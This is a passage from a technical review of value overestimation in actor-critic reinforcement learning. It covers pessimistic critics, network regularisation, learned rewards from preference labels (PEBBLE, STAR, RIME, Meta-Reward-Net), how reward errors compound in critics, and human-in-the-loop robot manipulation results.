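Optimistic Actor-Critic (Ciosek et al., 2019) computes the target from a pessimistic value estimate but chooses exploratory actions using an optimistic one, μ + βσ. With β = 1, action B in the first example has an optimistic value of 15, so the agent tries it. In continuous tasks, the method shifts the actor's mean action in the direction that increases the optimistic value fastest, with the step size set by a limit on KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues' auxiliary policy takes a very similar step, but towards a higher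 pessimistic value, because an agent with a fixed dataset can't learn from trying uncertain actions.

Ciosek and colleagues reported that optimistic exploration made learning more efficient on several continuous-control tasks. Their method also addresses the exploration objection by showing that a pessimistic target doesn't require pessimistic exploration. The objection applies most directly to methods such as CWAC and STAC, in which the actor itself maximises a penalised value.

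Özalp argues that disagreement between critics should encourage exploration, and that STAC therefore penalises only randomness in the target. But this penalty can also make an agent too cautious. In a test where an agent had to reach a goal past a danger zone, higher values of β made it take a detour, even though the direct route had the highest expected return. The test used one run per setting, so it illustrates the behaviour but doesn't measure its size. For the same two-legged walker, STAC's best β was 0.125 on rough terrain and 0.375 on easy terrain. Özalp suggests that strong pessimism may have prevented exploration in the harder task.

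Overestimation can help an agent explore. Gao, Lai and colleagues added a random bonus, averaging 1, to the reward once every 50 steps. SAC's return fell on HalfCheetah and Ant but rose on Hopper. They suggest that inflated values encouraged exploration on Hopper, but did not measure exploration directly.

### Regularising the network instead

*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* makes a broader case against pessimism. The study compares 64 versions of SAC, each made by choosing one of four options from each of three groups.

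- **Pessimism.** The minimum of two critics, TOP, GPL or none of these.
- **Network regularisation.** Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, weight decay or none of these. Spectral normalisation limits how strongly a layer can amplify changes in its input, and weight decay keeps the weights small.
- **Keeping the network able to learn.** Periodic resets, a different activation function, a different optimiser or none of these.

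The researchers tested every combination on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control suite and seven robot manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. They ran each version ten times per task, with either 2 or 16 updates per environment step, and estimated the critic's error from rollouts.

Layer normalisation and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Regularised agents did better without pessimism on both benchmarks, although TOP often helped on the control suite. GPL was the least reliable of the three forms of pessimism. Taking the minimum of two critics helped with walking and running on the control suite but greatly lowered returns on the manipulation tasks. It remained harmful on Hopper Hop even with other regularisation.

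Normalising the network can help, apparently by limiting the critic's output or slope. Layer normalisation gives the vector of activities in a layer with d units a length of about √d. If the critic's output is the dot product of that vector and a weight vector w, it can't exceed about ‖w‖√d, so it can't keep rising as the action moves away from the data. Spectral normalisation limits the critic's slope, which the actor follows. Neither method lowers an action's value just because the action is unfamiliar.

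However, no single regulariser worked best on every task. Layer normalisation was essential for the simulated dog tasks but did poorly on the manipulation tasks, where spectral normalisation was better. On the dog tasks, the choice of pessimism made little difference once the agent had layer normalisation and periodic resets. The study covers only SAC, with direct measurements of the robot's state instead of camera images.

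In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) combine bigger critic networks, strong regularisation and optimistic exploration. Their algorithm significantly outperformed the leading methods, including those that learn a model of the environment, on 40 tasks from the control suite, MetaWorld and MyoSuite, which simulates muscles and joints. They describe it as the first model-free algorithm to find near-optimal policies for the dog and humanoid tasks. This shows that an agent can do very well with optimistic exploration, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing pessimism, because the result comes from all three changes together.

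Later work suggests that regularisation does not always make pessimism unnecessary. *FastTD3* (2025) kept the minimum because, without layer normalisation, it generally worked better than the average of two critics on humanoid tasks. Özalp, who cites the 64-version study as a reason for regularising STAC, tested the question more directly. Even with layer normalisation and dropout, some pessimism improved the score on six of nine tasks. On Walker2d, for example, increasing β from 0 to 0.125 raised the score from 4,299 to 6,306. STAC has only one critic, though, so part of the benefit might disappear in an agent that averages several.

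The 2026 results therefore favour tuning β, with zero among the options, over using the minimum by default. They do not show how well the new penalties work on robot manipulation. Soffair and Katz, Özalp, and Gao, Lai and colleagues did not test on MetaWorld, where the minimum of two critics had done the most harm.

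## What changes when the reward is learned

The tests of pessimism described so far used given rewards, so only the critic could be wrong about an action's value. When the reward is learned, the critic's targets depend on the output of another imperfect model, so its estimates can be too high even if it fits those targets perfectly.

### Two errors in one gap

Gao, Lai and colleagues write a critic's estimate as the policy's true return plus a single approximation error. With a learned reward, this error has two parts. Let Q be the critic's estimate, and let V̂ and V be the policy's exact action values under the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r. Then

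Q − V = (Q − V̂) + (V̂ − V)

The first bracket is critic error. The second doesn't depend on the critic at all. The policy visits the same states whichever reward we add up, so V̂ and V differ only by the reward errors it meets on the way. If ε = r̂ − r is the reward error at one step, then

V̂ − V = E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …]

For example, suppose the critic's estimate is 60, and rollouts give a discounted sum of 52 for the learned reward and 40 for the true one. The estimate exceeds the true return by 20, of which 8 is critic error and 12 is accumulated reward error.

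Fujimoto and colleagues showed that a critic learns the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of its own residuals. With a learned reward, each future reward is r + ε, the true reward plus the reward model's error. Further training can shrink the residuals, but it also makes the critic reproduce ε more exactly.

The sum of reward errors has the same form as an action value, with ε in place of the reward. A critic that predicts distant rewards well therefore also leads the actor to distant reward errors. If r̂ is 5 too high in one state and correct everywhere else, and the discount factor is 0.99, an exact critic adds 0.99¹⁰ × 5 ≈ 4.5 to the value of an action that leads to that state in ten steps.

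### A bound on the reward part

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, a method for learning from preference labels that are sometimes wrong, give an upper limit on this second part. Let δ be the average absolute reward error over the states and actions that the current policy encounters. (This δ is unrelated to the critic's residual.) Then

E|V̂ − V| ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

The proof compares the two values one step at a time. At any state and action, V̂ and V differ by the reward error there plus γ times their difference at the next step. The reward error contributes at most δ on average. The difference at the next step splits in the same way, so the next reward error contributes at most γδ, the one after that at most γ²δ, and so on, for a total of at most δ/(1 − γ). The argument assumes that the policy's states and actions have the same distribution one step later, which holds in the long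 run in a task that never ends.

For δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5 with γ = 0.9 and 5 with γ = 0.99. The reward model in *RIME* outputs numbers between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted returns lie between −100 and 100.

The difference reaches this limit only if the reward errors all have the same sign. Independent errors with mean zero would mostly cancel out, as random residuals in the critic do. The theorem limits only the size of the difference, so it doesn't predict overestimation. A reward model that is 0.05 too low everywhere reaches the limit, as does one that is 0.05 too high. The theorem also leaves out critic error, because V̂ and V are both exact values.

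A more serious limitation is that δ describes only the current policy, which training changes. Suppose r̂ is 1 too high for one kind of behaviour and correct for everything else. If the policy behaves this way in 1 per cent of its steps, δ is 0.01 and the limit is 1. If training then makes the policy behave this way at every step, δ rises to 1 and the limit to 100, although the reward model hasn't changed.

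A short argument shows which way optimisation pushes the error. Let π̂ be the best policy under r̂ and π* the best policy under the true reward. Write J for a policy's true return and E for its discounted sum of reward errors, so its learned return is J + E. Because π̂ has the highest learned return,

J(π̂) + E(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + E(π*)

and therefore

E(π̂) − E(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π̂) ≥ 0

Let π̂ be the best policy under the learned reward r̂, and π* the best policy under the true reward. The total reward error (r̂ minus the true reward) along the path of π̂ exceeds the total along the path of π* by at least the difference in true return between π* and π̂. If the errors along the path of π* sum to zero, then r̂ cannot underestimate the return of π̂, and it overestimates that return whenever π̂ has a lower true return than π*. But if r̂ is far too low along the path of π*, it can underestimate the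 return of π̂ as well.

### The actor selects for both errors

In the earlier example with one continuous action, the true value was −½ka² and the critic's error was ga, where g had mean 0 and variance σ². Now let the reward be a learned one with an error of its own, ha, where h has mean 0 and variance τ² and is independent of g. The critic's estimate becomes

Q(a) = −½ka² + (g + h)a

The actor climbs to a = (g + h)/k. There the estimate is (g + h)²/2k and the true value is −(g + h)²/2k, so the expected gap is

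(σ² + τ²)/k

With k = 2 and σ = τ = 1, the gap is 1.0, compared with 0.5 for a given reward. The expected loss of true value also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5.

At the action the actor chooses, the critic error is g(g + h)/k, which averages σ²/k = 0.5, and the reward error is h(g + h)/k, which also averages 0.5. The average critic error is the same as with a given reward, so a researcher who compared the critic's estimates with rollouts under r̂ would measure an overestimate of 0.5 in both cases. In this example, a learned reward makes overestimation worse only if we measure the gap against the true reward.

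If g and h have a correlation of ρ, the expected gap is (σ² + τ² + 2ρστ)/k. With the same numbers, it is 1.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.5 at ρ = −0.5. Behaviour that is rare both in the replay buffer and among the labelled clips tends to have large errors of both kinds, but that alone doesn't give them the same sign.

The size of τ depends partly on how the reward model learns from its labels. Bai and colleagues point out that the usual preference loss pushes the rewards of preferred and rejected clips apart without limit. If the preferred clip's summed reward is higher by 2, the predicted probability of that preference is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. Doubling every reward raises the probability to 98 per cent and lowers the loss to 0.02, although the ranking was already right. Doubling r̂ everywhere would not change the best action, but a flexible network with only a hundred labels can also widen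 the gap by using features that separate those clips by chance and are unrelated to the task. The actor can then follow the resulting errors in slope.

*OPRIDE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from a fixed dataset with preference labels, likewise attributes value overestimation to over-optimised learned rewards. It argues that preference feedback is especially vulnerable to this because the labels are binary and sparse. A label records which of two clips is better but not by how much, so the reward model must infer the size of the difference from other comparisons.

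### All critics learn the same wrong reward

When TD3 uses a learned reward r̂, it trains both critics towards r̂ plus the discounted value of the next state, using the lower of the two target critics' estimates. Suppose the true reward for an action is 1, the reward model predicts 3, and both target critics estimate the next state's value at 50. The target is 3 + 0.99 × 50 = 52.5, but with the true reward it would be 50.5. Both critics learn 52.5, so the lower estimate is also 52.5. Their standard deviation is zero, so subtracting any multiple of it changes nothing.

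In the continuous example, the critics can also have errors of their own, g₁a and g₂a, where g₁ and g₂ are independent. The reward's slope error h cancels, so the two estimates at action a differ by |g₁ − g₂| × |a|. As in TD3, the actor follows the first critic. The table gives the average gap between the estimate and the true value, again for k = 2 and σ = τ = 1.

| Estimate | Given reward | Learned reward |
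|---|---|---|
| First critic alone | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lower of two critics | −0.03 | 0.39 |
| Lower of two critics with no error of their own | 0 | 0.50 |

Taking the minimum reduces the gap by 0.61 with the learned reward and by 0.53 with the given one. The reduction is larger with the learned reward because the reward error moves the actor further from zero, to actions on which the critics disagree more. The minimum therefore offsets a little of the reward error by accident. This offset disappears as the critics improve, and the last row still shows the full reward error of 0.50. A wider pessimistic margin could offset more of the error while the critics still disagree, but the size of their disagreement carries no information about h.

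A shared reward error makes the twin critics' total errors more correlated. Their correlation is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the shared reward error and σ is the standard deviation of each critic's own error. This is 0.5 when τ = σ and 0.9 when τ = 3σ.

Twin critics can still reduce the part of the error that comes from the critic. Blondé and colleagues used twin critics and target smoothing with rewards from a discriminator, and ran ablation tests to support both choices.

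Using several reward models doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) trains three reward networks and gives the critics the average of their outputs. If the three had independent slope errors, averaging would cut τ² to a third and the reward's part of the gap from 0.5 to 0.17. But networks trained on the same preference labels can share errors when a label is wrong or a comparison is missing. The critics also receive only the average, so they get no information about how much the reward models disagree.

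*OPRIDE* instead treats unusually high variance among value estimates as a sign that the reward is too high. This method can detect a reward error only if either the error makes the estimates differ, as it might if each critic trained on its own reward model, or the critics happen to disagree where the reward is wrong.

### Experience confirms the wrong reward

In the earlier example of corrective feedback, the critic rated action A at 14. The agent then tried A and received its true reward of 10, which lowered the estimate. If a frozen reward model assigns 14 to A, the agent receives 14 every time it tries A. More experience then makes the critic better at predicting r̂ but brings its estimate no closer to the true value.

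The next table shows how the expected gap in the continuous example changes as new data reduce the critic's slope variance σ², with k = 2 and τ = 1.

| σ² | Gap with a given reward | Gap with a frozen learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The data reduce both gaps by the same amount, but with the learned reward a gap of τ²/k = 0.5 remains. The actor also continues to choose h/k instead of the best action, which lowers the true value by 0.25 on average.

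If the agent faces a separate copy of the example at every step, and its actions don't affect which state comes next, the remaining gap adds up. With γ = 0.99, the total gap is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The critic's estimate is 25 above the best value any policy can achieve, and the agent's true value is 25 below that best value. If actions do affect the next state, the total may be larger, because the agent can steer towards states where r̂ is most inflated. It may also be smaller, if overrated actions lead to states where the agent can't repeat them.

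Only errors about the reward go uncorrected in this way. The transitions still come from the real environment, so if the critic wrongly predicts that an action leads to a good state, trying the action will show where it actually leads.

Critic errors and reward-model errors also enter the target at different points. The program evaluates the critic on the actor's next action, which the agent may never have tried, but evaluates the reward model only on stored actions, which the agent has taken. An inflated reward for an untried action therefore doesn't enter any target directly, though the critic may still overestimate its value by generalising from similar actions. Once the agent tries the action, the inflated reward goes into the buffer.

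With a frozen reward model, an agent can keep collecting new transitions, but its evidence about the reward is limited to a fixed set of labels. Cheng and colleagues' tests show that the quality and quantity of those labels can matter a lot. They used a script to answer the comparisons and flipped some of its answers at random. With 500 labels on a simulated walking task, their method's average return was 909 when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong and 493 when 30 per cent were. Doubling the number of labels at the higher error rate raised the return to 741. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, success fell from nearly 100 per cent to 39 per cent with more wrong labels, and doubling the number of labels raised it to 80 per cent. These five-run averages measure how reward error affected the policy's performance, but not how much the critic overestimated.

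### A reward that changes during training

Retraining the reward model on new labels can remove reward errors, but it also changes the critic's target. Suppose the current policy earns 0.5 per step under the old reward model and 0.3 under the new one. With γ = 0.99, its value falls from 50 to 30. If half the transitions in the buffer still have their old rewards, the critic trains on an average reward of 0.4 and settles at about 40.

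*PEBBLE* avoids this by relabelling the buffer, as part of a longer procedure.

1. **Explore.** Before there are any labels, the agent earns a bonus for reaching states that are far from the ones already in the buffer. This gives the teacher a varied set of clips to compare.
2. **Collect labels.** At regular intervals, the program shows the teacher pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and adds the answers to its set of preferences.
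3. **Retrain the reward model** on all the preferences collected so far.
4. **Relabel the buffer.** The program runs the new reward model on every stored transition and overwrites the old reward.
5. **Train the actor and critics** on the relabelled buffer until the next round of questions.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with *PEBBLE*, these rounds came every 5,000 steps on robot manipulation tasks and every 20,000 or 30,000 steps on walking and running tasks, and the reward model stayed frozen between rounds. In the original tests on a simulated four-legged robot with 1,400 labels, relabelling significantly improved the return, and adding the exploration phase improved it further.

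Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent with each other, but it doesn't update the critic, which still reflects the old reward. In the example, the first target after relabelling is 0.3 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.8, which is still almost 20 too high under the new reward. If every round of fitting brings the critic all the way to its targets, the overestimate shrinks by only 1 per cent per round and takes 69 rounds to halve.

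If the new labels raise the reward, the critic's estimates are too low for a while instead. The reward for the policy's own behaviour probably falls more often than it rises, because the actor has been moving towards actions that the old reward model overrated, and accurate labels will tend to lower the rewards for those actions.

Performance can also drop when training switches from the exploration bonus to the learned reward. *PEBBLE* keeps the actor from the exploration phase but resets the critic. Cheng and colleagues saw a drop at this point on two walking tasks where 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. They attribute it to a critic that learned from a biased reward and then gave the actor a poor signal. When they first trained the reward model to predict the exploration bonus and kept the old critic, the drop was smaller and the agent recovered faster.

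Discriminators can change the reward much more often. With the reward −log(1 − D), behaviour that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's has D = 1/2 and earns 0.69 per step, which gives it a value of about 69 at γ = 0.99. If the discriminator then learns to distinguish the two and D falls to 0.1, the same behaviour earns only 0.11 per step and its value falls to about 10.5. A critic that had learned the old value exactly now overestimates the new one by almost 59. Recomputing the reward whenever the program samples a transition, as Blondé and colleagues do, keeps outdated rewards out of the targets, but the critic still takes time to learn the new value.

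*Meta-Reward-Net* also makes the reward depend on the critic. In addition to using the usual preference loss, it updates a copy of the critic with the current rewards, tests whether the copy's values predict the teacher's preferences, and adjusts the reward model so that the next critic will predict them better. The labels therefore influence the critic more directly. However, the comparison is only approximate because it uses the critic's value for the first state and action of each clip. That value depends on what the current policy would do next, while the teacher judged what actually happened in the clip.

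### The constant that comparisons leave free

Some reward errors persist even with perfect labels. For example, comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant c that the reward model adds at every step.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward shifts every action value by c/(1 − γ) and doesn't affect the policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study such ambiguities in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They find that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data, and they analyse how this affects later uses of the reward, such as training a policy.

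The constant does affect the policy when some actions end the episode earlier than others. If n steps remain, including the current one, the constant c adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the action's return, which is larger for longer episodes if c is positive. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that a constant can then change which policies are optimal without changing any predicted preference. This problem also arose in the paper's experiments.

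For example, suppose reaching a goal earns a true reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. If the learned reward is 0.02 too high at every step and γ = 0.99, reaching the goal immediately is worth 1.02, but avoiding it forever is worth 2. Any constant error above about 0.0101 is enough to make the agent avoid the goal. A negative error can instead make the agent end the episode early. If a walking robot earns 0.2 per step until it falls, subtracting 0.3 from every reward leaves −0.1 for each further step, so falling immediately becomes the best choice.

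The sign of a discriminator's reward matters for the same reason. As this explanation predicts, the advantage Blondé and colleagues found for the always-positive form was smaller on HalfCheetah, their only task in which the agent can't end the episode early.

Normalising the learned reward to a mean of zero sets c by convention and adds no information about whether continuing is better than stopping. Comparisons between clips of different lengths could add some, because c affects the difference in their total rewards. With a 50-step clip and a 25-step clip, it changes that difference by 25c.

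*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* considers another solution, which assumes that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions fall less far short of the best possible ones. A constant that changes the best decisions would then also change the predicted preferences. This helps only if people judge clips by the quality of the decisions in them.

### When a learned reward is no worse

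A learned reward can have errors without adding to overestimation, for example when the errors are pessimistic. In the continuous example, suppose the reward model penalises large actions too heavily, with an error of −½pa² instead of ha. The actor then stops at g/(k + p), and the expected gap to the true value is σ²(k + p/2)/(k + p)². With k = 2, p = 2 and σ = 1, this is 0.19, compared with 0.5 for a given reward. The expected loss of true value also falls, from 0.25 to 0.06. The penalty helps because the best action in the example is small. If the reward model penalised the best action instead, the agent might never learn to use it.

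Reward errors also do no direct harm where the policy can't reach them. A reward model might greatly overrate a posture that the robot's joints don't allow, but no policy can collect that reward. Limits on the action can also reduce the harm. If h = 1 and the critic has no error of its own, the actor moves to 0.5 and the gap is 0.5, but a torque limit of 0.1 would keep the gap to 0.1. However, a policy that is still improving may later reach states where the errors do matter.

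Fresh labels on the agent's current behaviour can help correct the reward model. Once the actor adopts an overrated action, the action appears in new clips, and a teacher can mark those clips as worse. In the example with h = 1, the reward model rates the action 0.5 as 0.25 better than the action 0, although it is really 0.25 worse. For single steps, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 56 per cent chance that the teacher prefers 0.5 under the learned reward and 44 per cent under the true reward, so one noisy human answer is very weak evidence of the error. If the robot repeats the action throughout a 50-step clip, the differences add up to 12.5 in each direction, and one answer is almost decisive. *PEBBLE* did find that longer clips taught the agent more than single steps, but attributes this to the extra context they give.

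With enough accurate labels, the final policy can be as good as one trained on the true reward. *PEBBLE* matched the return of SAC with the true reward on three walking and running tasks, using 1,400 labels from a script that made no mistakes. With fewer labels, the results can be much worse. In Bai and colleagues' 2025 tests, *PEBBLE* averaged 53 per cent of SAC's score over six tasks, using 100 to 4,000 labels per task.

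Human labels also contain mistakes. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to label clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their labels conflicted with a reward function that experts had written for the task. The robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels with *RIME*, a method that filters out labels that are probably wrong.

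A given reward may poorly describe what people want. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, a simulated walker trained on the standard benchmark reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. When trained on a reward learned from 200 human comparisons, it walked on both. If the goal was a natural walk, the given reward was less accurate than the learned one.

Finally, a learned reward may be easier for the critic to fit. Blondé and colleagues note that neural critics have trouble representing sharp changes in reward, such as a jump from 0 to 1 when a task succeeds. A learned reward can rise gradually instead. If this lowers the critic's slope variance from σ² to s², the expected gap in the example changes from σ²/k to (s² + τ²)/k, so the learned reward is no worse as long as

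s² + τ² ≤ σ²

For example, if smoothing reduces the critic's slope noise from 1 to 0.5 and adds a reward error with τ = 0.5, the expected gap falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Bootstrapping makes the slope of the reward more important. Suppose the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between two situations, and each step multiplies this distance by at most C. If γC is below 1, the value changes by at most L/(1 − γC) per unit of distance. At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 9L for C = 0.9 and 100L for C = 1. So even a smooth reward can produce a steep value function if small differences between situations persist or grow.

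Blondé and colleagues used a penalty to limit the discriminator's slope and found that their imitation method needed some such limit to learn at all on the hardware they used. They also discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which ordinary regularisation such as dropout and weight decay often worked about as well as an explicit limit on the slope. These experiments support making a learned reward smooth, but they compared learned rewards with each other, so they don't test whether a smooth learned reward leads to less overestimation than a given one.

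## Measurements of overestimation with learned rewards

In theory, a learned reward can increase a critic's overestimation of the true return, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Few studies in control and robotics have measured which of these happens in practice. The most direct figures come from Bai and colleagues, who tested their preference-based method STAR on Cheetah Run, a task that rewards a simulated two-legged robot for running fast. Critics overestimated the true return by 32 per cent with SURF and 25 per cent with Meta-Reward-Net, two earlier methods, and by 7 per cent with STAR.

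### How STAR works

STAR adds two kinds of regularisation to *PEBBLE*, one for the reward model and one for the actor.

**Preference margin regularisation** softens the labels, so that training no longer pushes the rewards of the two clips apart without limit. In place of probabilities of 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, STAR uses 1 − ε and ε. The loss is then lowest when the summed rewards of the two clips differ by

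log((1 − ε)/ε)

With the usual ε = 0.05, this is 2.94, or about 0.06 per step for a 50-step clip. Without the softer labels, only the reward model's output range of −1 to 1 limits the difference, which can then reach 100.

**Policy regularisation** in STAR uses an additional, more cautious critic. This critic's target takes a soft maximum over actions in the replay buffer, so it never evaluates an action the agent hasn't tried. If half the stored actions have a value of 0 and half a value of 10, a standard soft maximum at STAR's temperature of 6 gives 6.9, between the average and the highest value. STAR turns the cautious critic's values into a reference policy that favours highly valued actions, and penalises the actor for diverging from it.

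Bai and colleagues prove that, in finite tasks, learning only from stored actions never gives a higher value than the one ordinary Q-learning would converge to. Both values depend on the learned reward, so the theorem does not rule out overestimation caused by errors in that reward.

For the measurement on Cheetah Run, a script that knew the true reward supplied 100 preference labels. During training, Bai and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared that average with the current policy's average discounted return under the true reward. They also removed each part of STAR in turn, but in that test they measured only how well the policies performed.

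| Version | Cheetah Run, return | Window Open, success | Sweep Into, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAR | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Without margin regularisation | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Without policy regularisation | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

On Cheetah Run, margin regularisation alone raised the return by 88, policy regularisation alone raised it by 118, and the two together raised it by 222, so their effects roughly added up. Bai and colleagues credit policy regularisation with the fall in overestimation, but they don't report the bias with either one alone, so the lower bias could also come from the change to the reward model.

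Other results suggest that the reward model was a large part of the problem. Tasks with 100 labels benefited from a larger ε, while tasks with 1,000 or 4,000 labels did best with a smaller one. Bai and colleagues infer that the reward model overfits less with more labels.

### What the percentages contain

On Cheetah Run, the true reward lies between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the true value lies between 0 and 100. The value under the learned reward lies between −100 and 100. The same behaviour can have quite different returns under the two rewards, partly because preference labels do not determine the reward's additive constant.

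Suppose a policy earns a true reward of 0.6 per step, which gives it a value of 60. If the learned reward for the same behaviour averages 0.75, a critic with no error of its own will estimate 75 and appear to overestimate by 25 per cent. If the learned reward averages 0.45 and the critic is 30 too high, the estimate is again 75. The published percentage is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. By the bound that Cheng and colleagues proved, a gap of 15 without any critic error requires an average reward error of at least 0.15 per step.

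Rescaling the learned reward could have reduced this problem. Bai and colleagues normalised the learned reward in a separate plot comparing it with the true reward over time, but they do not mention doing so for the value estimates.

The scale of the learned reward may also differ systematically between the methods. Because the script never makes a mistake, larger reward differences always fit its answers better, and ordinary preference training tends to push the reward for good behaviour towards the upper limit of 1. A critic that learned such a reward exactly would estimate a value near 100, however fast the robot ran. Margin regularisation weakens this tendency, so some of the drop from 25 to 7 per cent could come from smaller learned rewards rather than from the critic predicting them better.

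Several other features of the comparison affect the numbers:

- **The policies differ.** Each percentage divides by the true return of that method's own policy. A gap of 15 is 30 per cent of a return of 50 but only 20 per cent of a return of 75, so a better policy lowers the percentage even if the gap stays the same.
- **The starting states matter.** Bai and colleagues don't specify where their rollouts begin. If the robot earns nothing for 20 steps while it accelerates and 0.7 per step afterwards, its return from a standing start is 57. From a running start it is 70. Comparing accurate estimates for running states with returns from a standing start would show an overestimate of 22 per cent.
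- **The critics may include different things.** Meta-Reward-Net uses SAC, whose critic counts future entropy bonuses. The equations for STAR use TD3, whose critic doesn't.

The value comparison also lacks an agent trained on the given reward. Bai and colleagues trained SAC on the true reward to compare returns, but they did not report that agent's bias. So even if the 25 per cent were entirely critic error, we wouldn't know whether the same algorithm would overestimate less with a given reward.

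Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced SEER, STAR's predecessor, in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*. They plotted the same comparison for SURF, Meta-Reward-Net and SEER on Cheetah Run, again without a given-reward agent. They saw a clear overestimate that shrank with policy regularisation, but gave no percentages and didn't say which reward they used to calculate the true values. The SEER and STAR papers list identical scores for their methods on every fixed dataset, so their Cheetah Run results may also come from the same runs and shouldn't count as two independent measurements.

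If the two scales roughly match, the STAR figures show that these agents predicted more reward than they earned by the true measure. The figures don't isolate the critic's share of the excess.

### Critic accuracy in Meta-Reward-Net

Meta-Reward-Net adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic predicts preferences. Liu and colleagues tested whether this adjustment makes the critic more accurate. Their tests included SAC trained on the true reward, so they come closer to a comparison of given and learned rewards.

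They ran each method's critic on the same ten trajectories and computed the mean squared error between its outputs and what they call ground-truth action values. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Reward | Walker, 100 labels | Door Open, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | Learned | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| SURF | Learned | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.32 |
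| Meta-Reward-Net | Learned | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| SAC | Given | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |

*PEBBLE* trains its policy with SAC, so the gap between the *PEBBLE* and SAC rows is close to the effect of replacing the given reward with a learned one. The error was 71 per cent higher with the learned reward on Walker and 16 per cent higher on Door Open. Both differences are more than three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Meta-Reward-Net's advantage over *PEBBLE* is only about one and a half standard errors on each task, so there is weaker evidence that its technique makes the critic more accurate.

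But a squared error, like an absolute one, doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low.

The errors are also puzzlingly small. On Walker, action values can approach 100 with γ = 0.99, and a squared error of 0.12 would mean that the critic was typically wrong by only 0.35. Liu and colleagues probably rescaled the values, though the paper's main text doesn't explain how. If they gave the estimates and the true values the same mean, they would have removed any average bias.

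Using the same ten trajectories for every method makes the test more uniform, but each critic estimates the return of its own agent's policy, which may differ from the trajectories' returns. Suppose one of the trajectories earns 80 from some state, but *PEBBLE*'s weaker policy would earn only 60 from there. If the ground truth is the trajectory's return, a perfect critic for *PEBBLE* would show an error of about 20. Shared trajectories also contain fewer of the actions that each actor chose because its own critic overrated them, and overestimation should be worst on those actions.

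*PEBBLE*'s larger error suggests that critics are less accurate with a learned reward, but weaker policies could explain part of the difference. The error does not measure overestimation.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) did train one algorithm on both kinds of reward, but it measured learning speed rather than overestimation. It ran Q-learning on 100 different tasks with either the true reward or a function learned from 100,000 error-free preferences. The learned function approximated the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state. Q-learning learned faster with this function than with the true reward, and the difference was highly significant.

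Using the optimal advantage as the reward makes learning easy because it is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the agent can identify the best action from the immediate reward. The agent therefore depends much less on bootstrapped estimates of distant rewards. This means a learned reward can make value learning easier when labels are plentiful and accurate. The experiment doesn't show what happens with 100 labels, or whether the values were too high.

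### Human interventions on real robots

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, in which a person watches a robot learn and takes over when it goes wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that these interventions make the critic overestimate bad actions. If a person corrects a poor grasp and the episode then succeeds, the critic can give the poor grasp credit for the success.

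Their method, PACT, tries to remove this credit as follows.

1. **Find the poor segment.** A progress model, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how much of the task is complete. PACT marks a segment before an intervention when the estimate is about to fall by more than 0.045 within four steps.
2. **Compare two actions.** When the person takes over, PACT compares the critic's value for the robot's action with its value for the person's action. If the robot's action has the higher value, the difference becomes a penalty.
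3. **Lower the targets.** PACT subtracts the penalty from the critic's targets in the marked segment. It subtracts only 5 per cent of the penalty at the start of the segment and all of it at the end. For values of 0.50 and 0.42, the penalty grows from 0.004 to 0.08.
4. **Train the actor directly.** An extra loss moves the actor towards the person's action and away from its own.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on a robot arm. For each marked segment, they calculated the critic's estimate minus the discounted return that followed, using only successful episodes with an intervention.

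| Task | HIL-SERL bias | PACT bias | HIL-SERL success | PACT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | +0.029 | −0.042 | 85% | 95% |
| Insertion | +0.114 | −0.061 | 73% | 90% |
| Pick | +0.019 | −0.107 | 67% | 95% |
| Pick and place | +0.054 | −0.146 | 55% | 70% |
| Assembly | +0.060 | −0.152 | 10% | 62.5% |

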